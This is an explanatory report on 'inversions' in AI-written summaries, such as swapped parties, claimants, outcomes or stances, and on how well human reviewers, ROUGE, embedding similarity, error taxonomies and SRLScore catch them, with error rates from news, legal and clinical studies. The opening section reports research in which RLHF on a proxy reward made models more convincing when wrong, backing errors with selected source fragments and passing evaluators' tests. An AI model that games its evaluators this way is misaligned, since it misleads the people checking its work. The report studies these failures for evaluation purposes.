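Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The rates in the last column cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the specific reward, evaluators misjudged 58.5 percent of the answers, which is worse than random guessing.

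Lack of effort does not explain the change. Evaluators used their full three minutes on the passages before and after RLHF, and the programmers spent slightly longer on code from the model trained with RLHF. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for actual correctness instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often. The harm therefore seems to come from training on an imperfect stand-in for correctness rather than from further training itself.

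The study tested answers and programs, and did not count swapped roles or misattributed statements. Its models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. But an inverted summary could mislead readers in some of the same ways. Before RLHF, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. Afterward its arguments were more consistent. It also supported wrong answers with selected fragments of the passage, which made the errors harder to catch even for evaluators who went back to check. An inverted summary also consists of genuine pieces of the source, and if it repeats the same inversion throughout, it contains no internal contradiction that would reveal the error.

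### Skill, time and the source

Wen's evaluators made mistakes even though they had the source in front of them. They had three minutes to check 5,000 tokens, which most people would need around fifteen minutes to read, so they had to search for relevant lines, using the model's argument as a guide. Groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, had produced the test's correct answers. Having time to use the source therefore probably matters more than having access to it, although the experiment did not compare time limits.

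Technical skill did not protect the programmers either. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program. In cases that Wen and colleagues examined closely, faulty programs from the trained model passed all three to five of an evaluator's tests, while faulty programs from the original model typically failed the first. Similarly, when someone checks an inverted summary by looking up its names, dates and amounts, each successful search makes the summary look more reliable.

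People differ in how well they track roles. In Stella and Engelhardt's experiment, participants with lower verbal intelligence made more comprehension errors overall, and those with dyslexia made significantly more on passive and implausible sentences. Stella and Engelhardt also describe an earlier study by Wiseheart and colleagues, in which participants matched sentences to pictures of events equally plausible in either direction, such as a king kissing a queen. Readers with and without dyslexia were both 98 percent accurate on active sentences, but on passives those without dyslexia scored 95 percent and those with it 83 percent. Lawsuits between organizations are usually reversible in this way, since either party could have sued the other. A careful reader with the sentence in view should get most of them right, but 95 percent accuracy still means one error in twenty.

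Subject knowledge could help or hurt a reader's ability to spot inversions. A housing lawyer would notice a summary in which a court ordered something that courts cannot order. But the same lawyer may have seen many landlords sue tenants, and "Halden Properties sued the tenants' union" would match that experience. The Moses illusion suggests that readers who know the right answer can still miss an error if they don't stop to check. Expertise is probably most useful against inversions that produce an odd result, but when a model inverts something because the reversed version is more plausible, the result looks normal.

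### Counting shared words

Automatic scores avoid the limits of human memory and attention. The simplest ones count words. ROUGE, a family of scores long used to evaluate summaries, measures how much a summary overlaps with a reference text, normally a summary written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighboring words. A common version divides twice the number of matches by the total number of words, or pairs, in both texts. Identical texts score 1, and texts with no matches score 0.

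The court story gives a small example, with the source sentence serving as the reference:

> Reference: The tenants' union sued Halden Properties.
>
> Role inversion: Halden Properties sued the tenants' union.
>
> Correct passive: Halden Properties was sued by the tenants' union.

The reference and the role inversion contain the same six words, so ROUGE-1 is 2 × 6 / (6 + 6) = 1.00. They share three of their five adjacent word pairs ("the tenants'", "tenants' union" and "Halden Properties"), so ROUGE-2 is 2 × 3 / (5 + 5) = 0.60.

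The correct passive also contains all six words, but "was" and "by" make it eight words long. Its ROUGE-1 is 2 × 6 / (6 + 8), or about 0.86. It has seven word pairs and shares the same three, so its ROUGE-2 is 2 × 3 / (5 + 7) = 0.50. The false sentence scores higher on both measures because "was" and "by", which make the passive correct, also lower its scores.

Other versions of ROUGE don't solve the problem. One measures only how much of the reference appears in the summary and ignores extra words. It gives the correct passive and the inversion the same scores, 1.00 for single words and 0.60 for word pairs. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. That series is "the tenants' union" for both sentences, but the passive's extra words again lower its score, to about 0.43 against 0.50 for the inversion.

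The other three inversions can be scored the same way, by comparing both the inversion and a fair rewording with the source sentence.

| Inversion | False sentence: ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 | Accurate rewording | Rewording: ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant | 0.73, 0.67 | "Halden said it owed no deposits." | 0.36, 0.00 |
| Outcome | 0.67, 0.40 | "The court rejected the denial." | 0.67, 0.40 |
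| Stance | 0.91, 0.80 | "Councillor Ruiz, an opponent of the rent cap, criticised the ruling." | 0.73, 0.60 |

The outcome row is a tie because neither "accepted" nor "rejected" appears in "The court did not accept the denial". Many ROUGE programs first reduce words to their stems, so "accepted" matches "accept". With stemming, the false sentence's scores rise to 0.83 and 0.60, while the correct sentence's scores don't change.

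ROUGE does not always score false summaries above true ones, since a summary that copied the source sentences exactly would score 1.00 throughout, higher than every inversion. Different rewordings would also give different scores. But summaries are supposed to reword and condense, and ROUGE does not distinguish a harmless change of wording from one that reverses the meaning. The problem is worse in a long summary, where one swapped pair of names barely changes the total score.

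### Comparing meanings with embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers and is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings, even when the wording differs. Software then compares two texts by the cosine similarity of their lists. Using this measure, Denning and colleagues found that role-reversed sentences scored closer to the original than accurate passives did. Tests on a benchmark called FOF-Bench showed much the same bias toward similar wording in longer texts and with other kinds of factual error.

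In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) built the benchmark from 83,263 sets of three texts: an original passage from Wikipedia, scientific abstracts, short stories or reasoning exercises; a near-copy with one altered fact; and a rewrite that keeps the facts but changes the style. In one example, the original describes charged particles moving outside a magnesium surface. The near-copy replaces magnesium with beryllium, while the rewrite keeps magnesium but is much wordier. A model that tracked facts would place the rewrite closer to the original.

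The model Adeola tested ranked the altered near-copy as more similar to the original than the faithful rewrite in 99.58 percent of 8,327 held-out sets. The near-copies had an average similarity of 0.99 to the original, and the rewrites 0.83. Anyone who approved texts with a similarity above 0.9, for example, would have passed typical near-copies and rejected typical rewrites.

That figure is so extreme partly because the rewrites are much longer than the near-copies. The rewrites average 574 words, while the near-copies average 116, the same as the originals. Length clearly matters, since the near-copies' average lead was 0.12 in the quarter of sets with the least expanded rewrites and 0.22 in the quarter with the most expanded. Even in the first of these quarters, many rewrites were two or three times as long as the original, and the benchmark has no rewrites that match the near-copies in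 length. About one rewrite in six also exceeded the model's length limit, so the score left out its ending. Another language model wrote all the altered and rewritten texts, and nobody checked by hand how many contained accidental errors.

Adeola tested only one base model, with 80 million parameters, so larger embedding models may do better. The paper also gives one overall rate for all the alterations, with no separate rate for inversions. The alterations include swapped causes and effects, reversed conditions and changed directions, which resemble inversions, but also substituted names and altered numbers.

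Adeola retrained the model to place each faithful rewrite closer to its original than the matching near-copy. This shifted the comparison toward the rewrite in 98.5 percent of the test sets, but the retrained model still ranked the rewrite first in only 29.37 percent of sets, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Despite this improvement, the retrained model did worse on other tasks. One was classifying sentence pairs from SNLI, in which the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. A simple classifier sorted 71 percent of the pairs correctly using the original model's embeddings and 53 percent using the retrained model's. Another was scoring summaries from SummEval, which has 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles with expert ratings. The correlation between a summary's similarity to its article and the experts' ratings of its consistency with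 that article fell from 0.21 to 0.02, where 0 means no relationship.

Even before retraining, embedding similarity was a poor guide to faithfulness on SummEval. Its correlation with the experts' ratings of relevance was 0.41, about twice its correlation with their ratings of consistency. It seems better suited to checking whether a summary covers the right subject than whether the summary describes that subject accurately.

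Retraining worked unevenly across individual summaries. One article reported that the footballer Filipe Luis wanted to stay at Chelsea while Atletico Madrid considered bringing him back. In the summary, he said he did not think he was a player for Atletico Madrid. Experts rated its consistency 2 out of 5, and retraining correctly lowered its similarity from 0.87 to 0.64. Another summary combined real names from an article about Liverpool with false claims about drug use by one of the players. Experts also rated it 2 out of 5, but retraining raised its similarity from 0.41 to 0.89. Adeola calls this "entity overpowering", because the shared names outweighed the false claims about them. Inversions are especially susceptible to this because they share all their names with the source.

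Retraining also penalized summaries for omitting details. Experts gave full marks for consistency to a summary of a story about Chelsea and the player Yoshinori Muto, yet its similarity fell from 0.91 to 0.45 because, like any summary, it left out some of the article's details. Cosine similarity is the same whichever text comes first, even though the source should support everything in the summary and the summary need not include everything in the source. Raising the similarity required for approval would therefore reject many short, accurate summaries and still approve a long one that follows the source closely but swaps the parties.

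## Naming the errors and counting them in real use

If a summary says "Halden Properties sued the tenants' union" when the union sued Halden, a reviewer can call the error a role inversion. Published studies of errors rarely use that name and instead put inversions in broader categories. Anyone who wants to know how common inversions are has to work out which category each study puts them in.

### The seven FRANK categories

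In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) sort factual errors in summaries by which part of the meaning is wrong. Their scheme is based on the semantic frame, which is an event, relation or state together with its participants. The word that names the event, usually a verb, is the predicate. Some participants are essential to the event, such as the plaintiff and defendant in a lawsuit, while details such as time and place are optional.

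Three of the seven categories cover mistakes in the predicate, the essential participants and the optional details. Two cover references and links between sentences. The last two cover statements that nobody can check against the source.

Pagnoni and colleagues illustrate all seven error types with a short text about vaccines. In it, the FDA, the US drug regulator, approves the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after a 2014 outbreak. Scientists sequenced Ebola's DNA, then identified possible vaccines and finally ran successful trials. They do not expect a COVID-19 vaccine that year, although trials have started.

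| Category | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate error | The event or relation | "The Ebola vaccine was rejected by the FDA in 2019." |
| Entity error | An essential participant, or a description of one | "The COVID-19 vaccine was approved by the FDA in 2019." |
| Circumstance error | The time, place, manner or another detail | "The first vaccine for Ebola was approved by the FDA in 2014." |
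| Coreference error | A pronoun or other reference, which points to the wrong thing or to nothing | "They say a vaccine for COVID-19 is unlikely", after a sentence that mentions no people |
| Discourse link error | The order of statements, or a causal link between them | Scientists run the trials first and sequence the DNA afterward |
| Out-of-article error | The statement has no basis in the source | "China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine." |
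| Grammatical error | The sentence is too garbled to mean anything | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started." |

The first two examples are close to inversions. Turning an approval into a rejection is an outcome inversion. Moving the approval from the Ebola vaccine to the COVID-19 vaccine resembles the error in the Butner sentence, which attributed Larry Hall's punishment to James Keene.

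### Where the inversions fall

The four faulty sentences about the court case divide between the same two categories.

| Faulty sentence | Inversion | FRANK category |
|---|---|---|
| "Halden Properties sued the tenants' union." | Role | Entity error |
| "The union denied owing any deposits." | Claimant | Entity error |
| "The court accepted the denial." | Outcome | Predicate error |
| "Councillor Ruiz, who had backed the rent cap, criticised the ruling." | Stance | Predicate error |

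The role inversion is the clearest case because the definition of an entity error explicitly includes participants who have swapped places. How the other errors are classified depends on their wording. If the summary read "The union sued, and it denied owing any deposits", the mistake would be in the pronoun "it", and an annotator could label it a coreference error. If the summary described Ruiz as "a supporter of the rent cap", the mistake would be a wrong description of a participant, which is an entity error. The published counts would differ even though the reader would come away with the same false belief in each case.

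The entity category also includes many errors that aren't swaps, including wrong names and wrong descriptions, such as a mistaken job title. Two systems that each make an entity error in 10 percent of their summaries would have the same published rate, even if one system's errors all confused the two sides of a dispute and the other's were all wrong job titles. That rate would also leave out every outcome inversion.

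Pagnoni and colleagues applied the scheme to 2,250 machine-written summaries of news articles. At least one factual error appeared in 43 percent of the summaries in one collection, where they averaged three sentences, and in 92 percent of those in the other, where they were one sentence long. Entity errors were among the two most common kinds in both collections, but the paper has no separate figure for swaps. The models were older than today's assistants, so the rates are now mostly of historical interest.

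Researchers who borrow the scheme sometimes make it coarser. *FRSUM* (2022) merges coreference, discourse link and grammatical errors into "other", on the grounds that they seldom appear in generated summaries. But coreference errors were one of the two most common kinds in the longer FRANK summaries. With the merged categories, a claimant swap that depends on a pronoun would count as "other", along with garbled grammar. Studies of dialogue add categories because speakers in a conversation are especially easy to confuse.

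### Errors in news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC built a different scheme from mistakes that journalists found in AI assistants' answers about the news. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) lists 38 "failure modes", of which four bear most directly on inversions:

- Entities and relations: Perplexity answered that Vladimir Putin had been president of Russia for 25 years. He was prime minister for four of them, and the assistant may have been misled by a source which mentioned that he had ruled for 25 years.
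- Causal relations: ChatGPT blamed a stock market crash in April 2025 on Donald Trump's "tariff escalation". According to the evaluator from Radio-Canada, the cause was the announcement of "reciprocal" tariffs on April 2, not the escalating dispute with the United States' North American partners.
- Speaker attribution: Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economic affairs minister, called a minerals deal with the United States "balanced and fair". ChatGPT gave the quote to Volodymyr Zelensky, although the source it cited named the right speaker.
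- Attribution of opinion: Gemini wrote that "critics, including SVT and other news sources" thought Viktor Orbán's reforms had undermined democratic institutions. The Swedish broadcaster SVT had not taken that position.

Only the last two examples are inversions, and both are claimant swaps. The Putin answer applies a true statement about one office to another, and the tariff answer gives the wrong cause. An answer that exchanged cause and effect would also fall in the causal relations category and would be closer to a role inversion, but neither of the toolkit's examples does that.

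The error in the Svyrydenko quote would be hard to catch without opening the source, because Zelensky led the government that made the deal and praise for it sounds natural coming from him. The SVT error could do more damage, because it makes a news organization look like a party to the argument.

A related error is leaving out the speaker. Copilot stated as fact that the United States was imposing tariffs equivalent to those of its trading partners. This was the White House's account, which several economists had refuted. The reader can't tell whose claim it is, but this is not a claimant swap, because no one is credited with another person's words.

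The toolkit also splits inversions across several entries. It has one entry for quotes attributed to the wrong speaker and another for opinions attributed to the wrong holder. "Halden Properties sued the tenants' union" could go under entities and relations or under "lack of fidelity to sources". The latter is more general and would also cover the example of the court accepting the denial. The entries overlap by design, and the toolkit includes no counts for any of them.

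### A labeling procedure

The four names for inversions are narrower than these categories, but people will produce comparable counts only if they apply the names in the same way. The procedure below handles one statement at a time. The sentence about Councillor Ruiz has to be split first, because it makes one statement about the rent cap and another about the ruling. The labeler also replaces each pronoun with the name it stands for, and then compares the statement with the source in this order:

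1. Find the event. Match it by subject and not by the exact verb, because an inversion may have changed the verb. If the source contains no such event, the statement is an invention and needs no further comparison.
2. Compare the participants whom the statement names, leaving anyone who is speaking for the next step. If one participant has taken another's part, label the error a role inversion. If the name belongs to someone with no part in the source's events, label it a wrong name.
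3. Find who makes the claim. If a statement, denial or accusation has passed to a different person or body, label it a claimant swap. If a claim has become a plain fact, label it a lost attribution.
4. Compare the outcome, including any "not", with the last decision that the source reports. If it is the opposite, label it an outcome inversion.
5. Compare each person's position on the question at issue. If it is the opposite, label it a stance inversion.

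The first mismatch supplies the label, and the labeler notes any others separately.

| Statement | What matches | First mismatch | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Halden Properties sued the tenants' union." | There was a lawsuit | Who sued whom | Role inversion |
| "The union denied owing any deposits." | There was a denial about deposits | Who made it | Claimant swap |
| "The court accepted the denial." | The court considered Halden's denial | What it decided | Outcome inversion |
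| Ruiz "had backed the rent cap" | Ruiz had a position on the cap | Which side | Stance inversion |
| "Halden Properties was sued by the tenants' union." | Everything | None | Correct |

The claimant swap also changes who seems to owe the deposits. This change gets no separate label because "owing" has no named subject to compare in the second step.

A real error can contain two inversions. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested AI tools for legal research, including one from Westlaw, a large legal database. One answer from the Westlaw tool stated that the Supreme Court of Alaska had opposed allowing claims for emotional damage after a misdiagnosis when the patient has no physical injury. A trial court had taken that view, and the Supreme Court reversed it. The answer credits the view to the wrong court and presents a rejected view as the one that prevailed.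 One labeler might reasonably choose "claimant swap" and another "outcome inversion". Under the fixed order, both would write "claimant swap" first and record the reversed outcome as a second mismatch.

Even trained people agree less about which kind of error a sentence contains than about whether it contains one. In the FRANK study, three crowd workers labeled each sentence after a tutorial and a qualification test. On whether a sentence was factual, 91 percent of workers agreed with the majority. On the category of error, 74 percent did, even though this measure covered only sentences that all three had judged to be wrong. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.58 on factuality and 0.39 on category, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would produce. The total number of inversions in a sample is therefore likely to be more reliable than the number of each kind.

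Labelers should also decide before they see a model's opinion. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) had two experts recheck part of an older dataset, whose annotators had seen a language model's proposed labels while working. When those annotators were wrong, they had agreed with the model 95 percent of the time. For their own dataset, Min and colleagues showed annotators arguments for and against each sentence. Measured against the experts, these labels had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful sentences) of 93 percent, compared with 80 percent for the older set. The two datasets contain different summaries, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

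### How often such errors occur

Min and colleagues also measured errors in summaries of news, reports, medical papers, bookings, meetings and interviews. Three other studies cover work in which mistakes have direct consequences. In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the study behind the toolkit, journalists assessed answers about current affairs. Magesh and colleagues asked each research tool 202 legal questions. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, by Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), doctors checked medical notes that GPT-4 wrote from consultation transcripts.

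| Study | Systems | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, 2025 | An issue that could materially mislead a user | 45% of more than 3,000 answers |
| Magesh and colleagues | Three legal research tools, spring 2024 | A false statement, or a citation that does not support the claim | 17% to 33% of answers, depending on the tool |
| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4 | A sentence without support in the transcript | 1.47% of 12,999 sentences |
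| Min and colleagues | Six large language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A sentence with a factual error | About 11% to 17% of sentences in English |

Each of these rates covers a much wider class of errors than inversions, and no study isolates all four kinds. Min and colleagues chart only broad error types.

The rates also have different denominators. The clinical figure is a share of sentences and the news figure is a share of whole answers, so the thirtyfold gap between them is misleading. The 191 faulty clinical sentences came from 450 notes averaging 29 sentences each. If no two of them fell in the same note, 42 percent of the notes contained an error, which is close to the 45 percent for news. The real share is lower if any note had more than one. Answer length similarly complicates the legal figures. The Westlaw tool had the highest error rate, but it also wrote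 the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 and 175 for the other two tools, so each answer had more chances to contain a mistake.

#### News

Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed the answers. Each broadcaster put the same 30 questions to all four assistants, and some added their own, so most of the answers concern a small set of topics. Sourcing problems affected 31 percent of the answers and major accuracy problems 20 percent; some answers had both. Gemini had a significant sourcing problem in 72 percent of its answers, which raised the sourcing average considerably. Every other assistant was below 25 percent, according to the full report by the EBU and BBC.

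Neither figure measures the rate of inversions. The accuracy group includes invented and outdated facts, and the sourcing group includes answers without sources. Claimant swaps could fall in either group, because the report treats an incorrect claim misattributed to a publisher as a sourcing error. The 20 percent is therefore not a reliable upper limit on inversions.

#### Law

The legal study gives much better evidence of what inversions look like in practice. Magesh and colleagues print ten of the Westlaw tool's errors, and seven are inversions of some kind. Besides the Alaska case, three answers state the opposite of what a court held. Another says a court found a federal statute unconstitutional, when the court had rejected the defendant's argument that it was. This is the same error as "The court accepted the denial".

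The other two credit a court with someone else's words or decision. The tool wrote that the court in a case about the online game Second Life recognized users' full intellectual property rights in what they made there. The court was actually describing an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game. The tool also attributed a ruling by a panel of Ninth Circuit judges to the full court, which had overruled the panel.

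Magesh and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate kinds of failure, so seven out of ten is not a rate. They also counted the causes of each tool's faulty answers. "Reasoning errors", the group in which they place the Second Life answer, contributed to 61 percent of faulty answers from the Westlaw tool, 49 percent from Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI and 28 percent from LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI. But that group includes other elementary mistakes, and an answer that relies on an overruled decision may belong under "inapplicable authority" instead.

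Their definition of an error also differs from unfaithfulness because they judged answers against the law as it stood, so a tool could summarize an overruled case accurately and still be wrong. They wrote many of the questions to be difficult, and they caution that their rates don't estimate how often lawyers meet errors in ordinary use. At least one of the tools has changed since the test, because LexisNexis released a second version.

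#### Medicine

The clinical study comes closest to counting inversions separately. Asgari and colleagues divided the 191 unsupported sentences into 82 fabrications, 56 negations, 33 that mixed unrelated topics and 20 that gave a cause nobody had stated. A negation denies a clinically relevant fact, as when a patient reports an allergy and the note records none. Of the four inversions, negation most resembles an outcome inversion.

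Negations made up 0.43 percent of all sentences, or about one for every eight notes. Most were in the plan section, which often contains instructions for colleagues or patients. The count excludes errors that swap one person for another. If a patient described their mother's diabetes and the note recorded it as the patient's own, the error would have to go into another group because nothing was negated.

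Two doctors checked each note and a senior clinician settled disagreements, so the labelling was probably careful. But the average combines 18 experiments with very different results. In one, GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. That experiment produced 54 hallucinations, compared with 9 in one that used a structured prompt and no list. Another experiment started from notes that already contained errors. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which has its own note-writing product. They tested only GPT-4, which newer models have since overtaken.

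### Newer measurements

None of the three studies of news, law and medicine appears to have been repeated in 2026. The news study was a second round, following BBC research published in February 2025, and the EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue on a rolling basis. In July 2026, however, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures.

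*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report in a separate series by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. Staff questioned leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored their answers to 22 questions for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were reliable, but recurring faults included outdated information and rules from one part of the United Kingdom presented as if they applied everywhere. These are errors of time and scope, and the five criteria do not count inversions separately.

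An organization that needs to know the inversion rate in its own summaries will therefore have to label a sample, possibly a large one. If inversions were as common as the negations in the clinical notes and occurred independently, a labeler would need to check about 700 sentences to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

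## Comparing who did what with semantic role labels

A semantic role labeler can automate part of the comparison by marking the agent and patient of each verb in a source and its summary. A program can then check whether the same party sued in both. Grammar should affect this check much less than it affects ROUGE, because the tenants' union is the agent whether the sentence is active or passive.

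Most labelers follow PropBank, a collection of annotated sentences with a list of roles for each sense of each verb. PropBank numbers the main roles instead of naming them. ARG0 is usually the agent and ARG1 the patient, while the meaning of ARG2 depends on the verb. Time, place and negation have their own labels.

### From sentences to a score

Fan, Aumiller and Gertz (2023), in *Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling*, turn these labels into a checker named SRLScore. For every verb, it builds a tuple, an ordered list with seven slots: agent, negation, relation (the verb itself), patient, recipient, time and location. A slot stays empty if the sentence has nothing to put in it. The court story yields these tuples, leaving aside "owing", which has no subject of its own:

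| Relation | Agent | Negation | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| sue | the tenants' union | | Halden Properties |
| deny | Halden | | owing any deposits |
| accept | the court | not | the denial |
| oppose | Councillor Ruiz | | the rent cap |
| criticise | Councillor Ruiz | | the ruling |

Recipient, time and location are empty throughout.

To score a summary tuple *s*, SRLScore compares it slot by slot with each source tuple *r*. It ignores slots that are empty in *s*, because a summary can leave out a date or a place and still be accurate. Each remaining slot *i* has a similarity between 0 and 1 and a weight *w*, which by default is 1/7 for every slot. Dividing by the combined weight of the filled slots lets a tuple with three filled slots reach the same maximum of 1 as a tuple with seven:

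> match(s, r) = Σ wᵢ · sim(sᵢ, rᵢ) / Σ wᵢ, with both sums over the slots that s fills

SRLScore keeps the best match for each summary tuple and averages these over the *n* tuples in the summary:

> SRLScore = (1/n) · Σₛ maxᵣ match(s, r)

In the simplest version, two phrases have a similarity of 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise. With equal weights, the match score is the share of filled summary slots that agree with the source tuple. The role inversion has Halden Properties as agent, "sue" as relation and the tenants' union as patient. Its best match is the source's "sue" tuple, which shares only the verb, so the inversion scores 1/3. The correct passive fills the same three slots with the right parties and scores 1.

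| Sentence | Slots that agree with the source | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Role: "Halden Properties sued the tenants' union." | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| Claimant: "The union denied owing any deposits." | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| Outcome: "The court accepted the denial." | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| Stance: "Councillor Ruiz, who had backed the rent cap, criticised the ruling." | 2 of 3 for "back", 3 of 3 for "criticise" | 0.83 |
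| Control: "Halden Properties was sued by the tenants' union." | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |

This is a clear improvement on ROUGE, which scored the role inversion higher than the correct passive. But the outcome inversion has a perfect score, so no cutoff can separate all the errors from the control.

The labels in the table are also tidier than real ones, with verbs in their base form and names free of surrounding words. *Revisiting Semantic Role Labeling* (Youm, Jones and Dorr, 2026) includes an example where the agent of a passive sentence is given as "by engineers", with the preposition. If a labeler returned "by the tenants' union" for the control, exact matching would count the agent as wrong and lower the score to 2/3.

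Fan and colleagues therefore also tried softer comparisons. One measures the share of words in the summary's slot that also appear in the source's slot. It scores "by the tenants' union" at 3/4, which brings the control to about 0.92. Another compares embeddings of the words, so that a reworded phrase can get partial credit. But the names of two organizations in a lawsuit may also have similar embeddings. If "Halden Properties" and "the tenants' union" had a similarity of 0.5, the role inversion would score (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.67, twice its score with exact matching.

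### Diluted swaps and missing negations

Because SRLScore averages over tuples, a serious error can have little effect on the score of a long, otherwise accurate summary. If nine of a summary's ten tuples are correct and the tenth is the role inversion, the score is (9 + 1/3) / 10, or about 0.93. With one inversion in twenty tuples, the score is about 0.97.

Matching details within a tuple also make a swap count for less. If both texts gave the month and city of the lawsuit, the inverted version would match the source on the verb, time and location, and would score 3/5 instead of 1/3. Readers would still wrongly believe that the landlord sued.

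SRLScore can also give a high score to a summary that gets a name wrong. One of the real summaries that Fan and colleagues examined attributed the cricketer Chris Tremlett's retirement to James Tremlett. Human raters gave it 0 for factuality, while SRLScore gave it 0.87. Fan and colleagues call the raters' approach "strike-out scoring", in which one mistake can be enough for a low score, whereas SRLScore adds credit for each correct part.

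"The court accepted the denial" gets a perfect score for a different reason. It has no negation, so its negation slot is empty, and SRLScore skips empty summary slots. The "not" in the source is therefore never compared. The opposite error, adding "not" to a decision that the source reported without one, would lower the tuple's score to 3/4, because the summary's negation slot would be full and the source's would be empty.

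The accurate sentence "The court rejected the denial" scores only 2/3 because its verb differs from the source's. A reviewer who sorted these sentences from lowest score to highest would read the true one first and might never reach the false one.

Taking the minimum over tuples instead of the average prevents correct tuples from diluting an error. The summary with nine correct tuples and one inversion then scores 1/3, and adding more correct tuples would not raise its score. Fan and colleagues also suggest moving toward strike-out scoring, but warn that it needs accurate labels. If a labeler mislabeled 5 percent of tuples at random, about 40 percent of accurate ten-tuple summaries would contain at least one mislabeled tuple. Rewording would also cause false alarms. In another of their examples, the source says the head of the advertising group Dentsu is to "step down" and the summary says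 the chief executive will "resign". Raters accepted the summary, but even the averaged score was 0.10. The minimum is therefore better for deciding which sentence a person should check first than for rejecting summaries automatically.

The obvious fix for negation is to compare that slot even when it is empty, treating an empty slot as "affirmative". The outcome inversion then falls from 1 to 0.75, because it matches on three of the four slots. But the role inversion rises from 0.33 to 0.50, because its negation slot now counts as a match. "The court rejected the denial" falls to 0.50, because "reject" has no "not" beside it, so the false account of the ruling still scores higher than the true one.

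It would be safer to take negation out of the average and use a separate rule that flags any summary tuple that matches a source tuple except for a "not". A list of opposites could then help the program treat "reject" as "not accept". A similar rule could catch swaps by flagging a tuple when the verb is the same but the agent and patient have traded places. The tuples already contain the information for both rules, and a reviewer can see what to look for from a flag but not from an average of 0.93.

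### Agreement with human ratings

Fan and colleagues tested how well SRLScore correlates with people's ratings of how factual a summary is, using three sets of news summaries. Two come from QAGS, with 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and 239 one-sentence summaries from the BBC dataset XSum, all rated by crowd workers. The third is SummEval, for which they used the experts' ratings. The table compares the base version of SRLScore with ROUGE-1 and two other factuality scores, BARTScore and CoCo. BARTScore uses the probability that a language model assigns to the summary, and CoCo measures how much that probability depends on the source.

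| Score | QAGS, CNN/Daily Mail | QAGS, XSum | SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.34 | −0.01 | 0.13 |
| BARTScore, tuned on CNN/Daily Mail | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| CoCo, span version | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| SRLScore, base | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.43 |

The differences between SRLScore, BARTScore and CoCo were not statistically significant on any of the three sets, partly because the sets are small. Fan and colleagues say the lack of significance casts doubt on claims that one such score is the best. Even the large gap between SRLScore and ROUGE-1 on XSum was not significant.

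The SRLScore row also makes the method look slightly better than it is, because it uses whichever way of comparing phrases worked best on each set. With exact matching throughout, the correlations are 0.61, 0.14 and 0.37. Dividing by the filled slots seems to help. Without that step, a summary loses points for every detail it leaves out, and the correlation on the first set drops from 0.67 to 0.59, although this difference was not significant either. An optional coreference step, which adds alternative names for each party, gave mixed results and made the program about eight times slower.

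These figures measure whether summaries with higher scores tend to have higher ratings, across every kind of error, so they are not detection rates for inversions. A metric could reach a correlation of 0.67 by responding to invented names and dates while missing most swaps. The formula gives good reason to expect SRLScore to respond to role inversions in short summaries, but the correlations don't show whether it does.

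### One sale, two verbs

Some pairs of verbs describe the same event from opposite sides. If Halden sold a building to a charity, the charity bought it from Halden. PropBank gives each verb its own roles, so the seller is the agent of "sell" and the buyer is the agent of "buy". The other party is ARG2 in both cases. SRLScore puts every ARG2 in the recipient slot, which the SRLScore paper acknowledges is a simplification.

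If the source is "Halden sold the building to a charity", the correct summary "A charity bought the building from Halden" matches it only on the building and scores 1/4. The false summary "A charity sold the building to Halden" matches it on the building and the verb, and scores 2/4. The same problem occurs with lending and borrowing, and with defeating someone and losing to them.

A labeler could avoid this by using roles that belong to the event instead of the verb. FrameNet, an older inventory, labels a Buyer and a Seller whichever verb the sentence uses. Using such roles need not make labeling less accurate. In *Exploring Non-Verbal Predicates in Semantic Role Labeling*, Orlando, Conia and Navigli (2023) trained one system on four versions of the same sentences, each with a different set of roles. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of the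 correct labels it found, was 88.1 with PropBank's roles and 89.4 with FrameNet's. The comparison covers only sentences whose labels could be converted between the inventories, which may leave out difficult sentences.

### Events inside nouns

SRLScore builds its tuples from verbs, but nouns describe events too. Orlando and colleagues give the example of a headline about a "Sensational robbery at the bank" and two suspects on the loose. The robbery is the event and the suspects are its agents, but no verb connects them.

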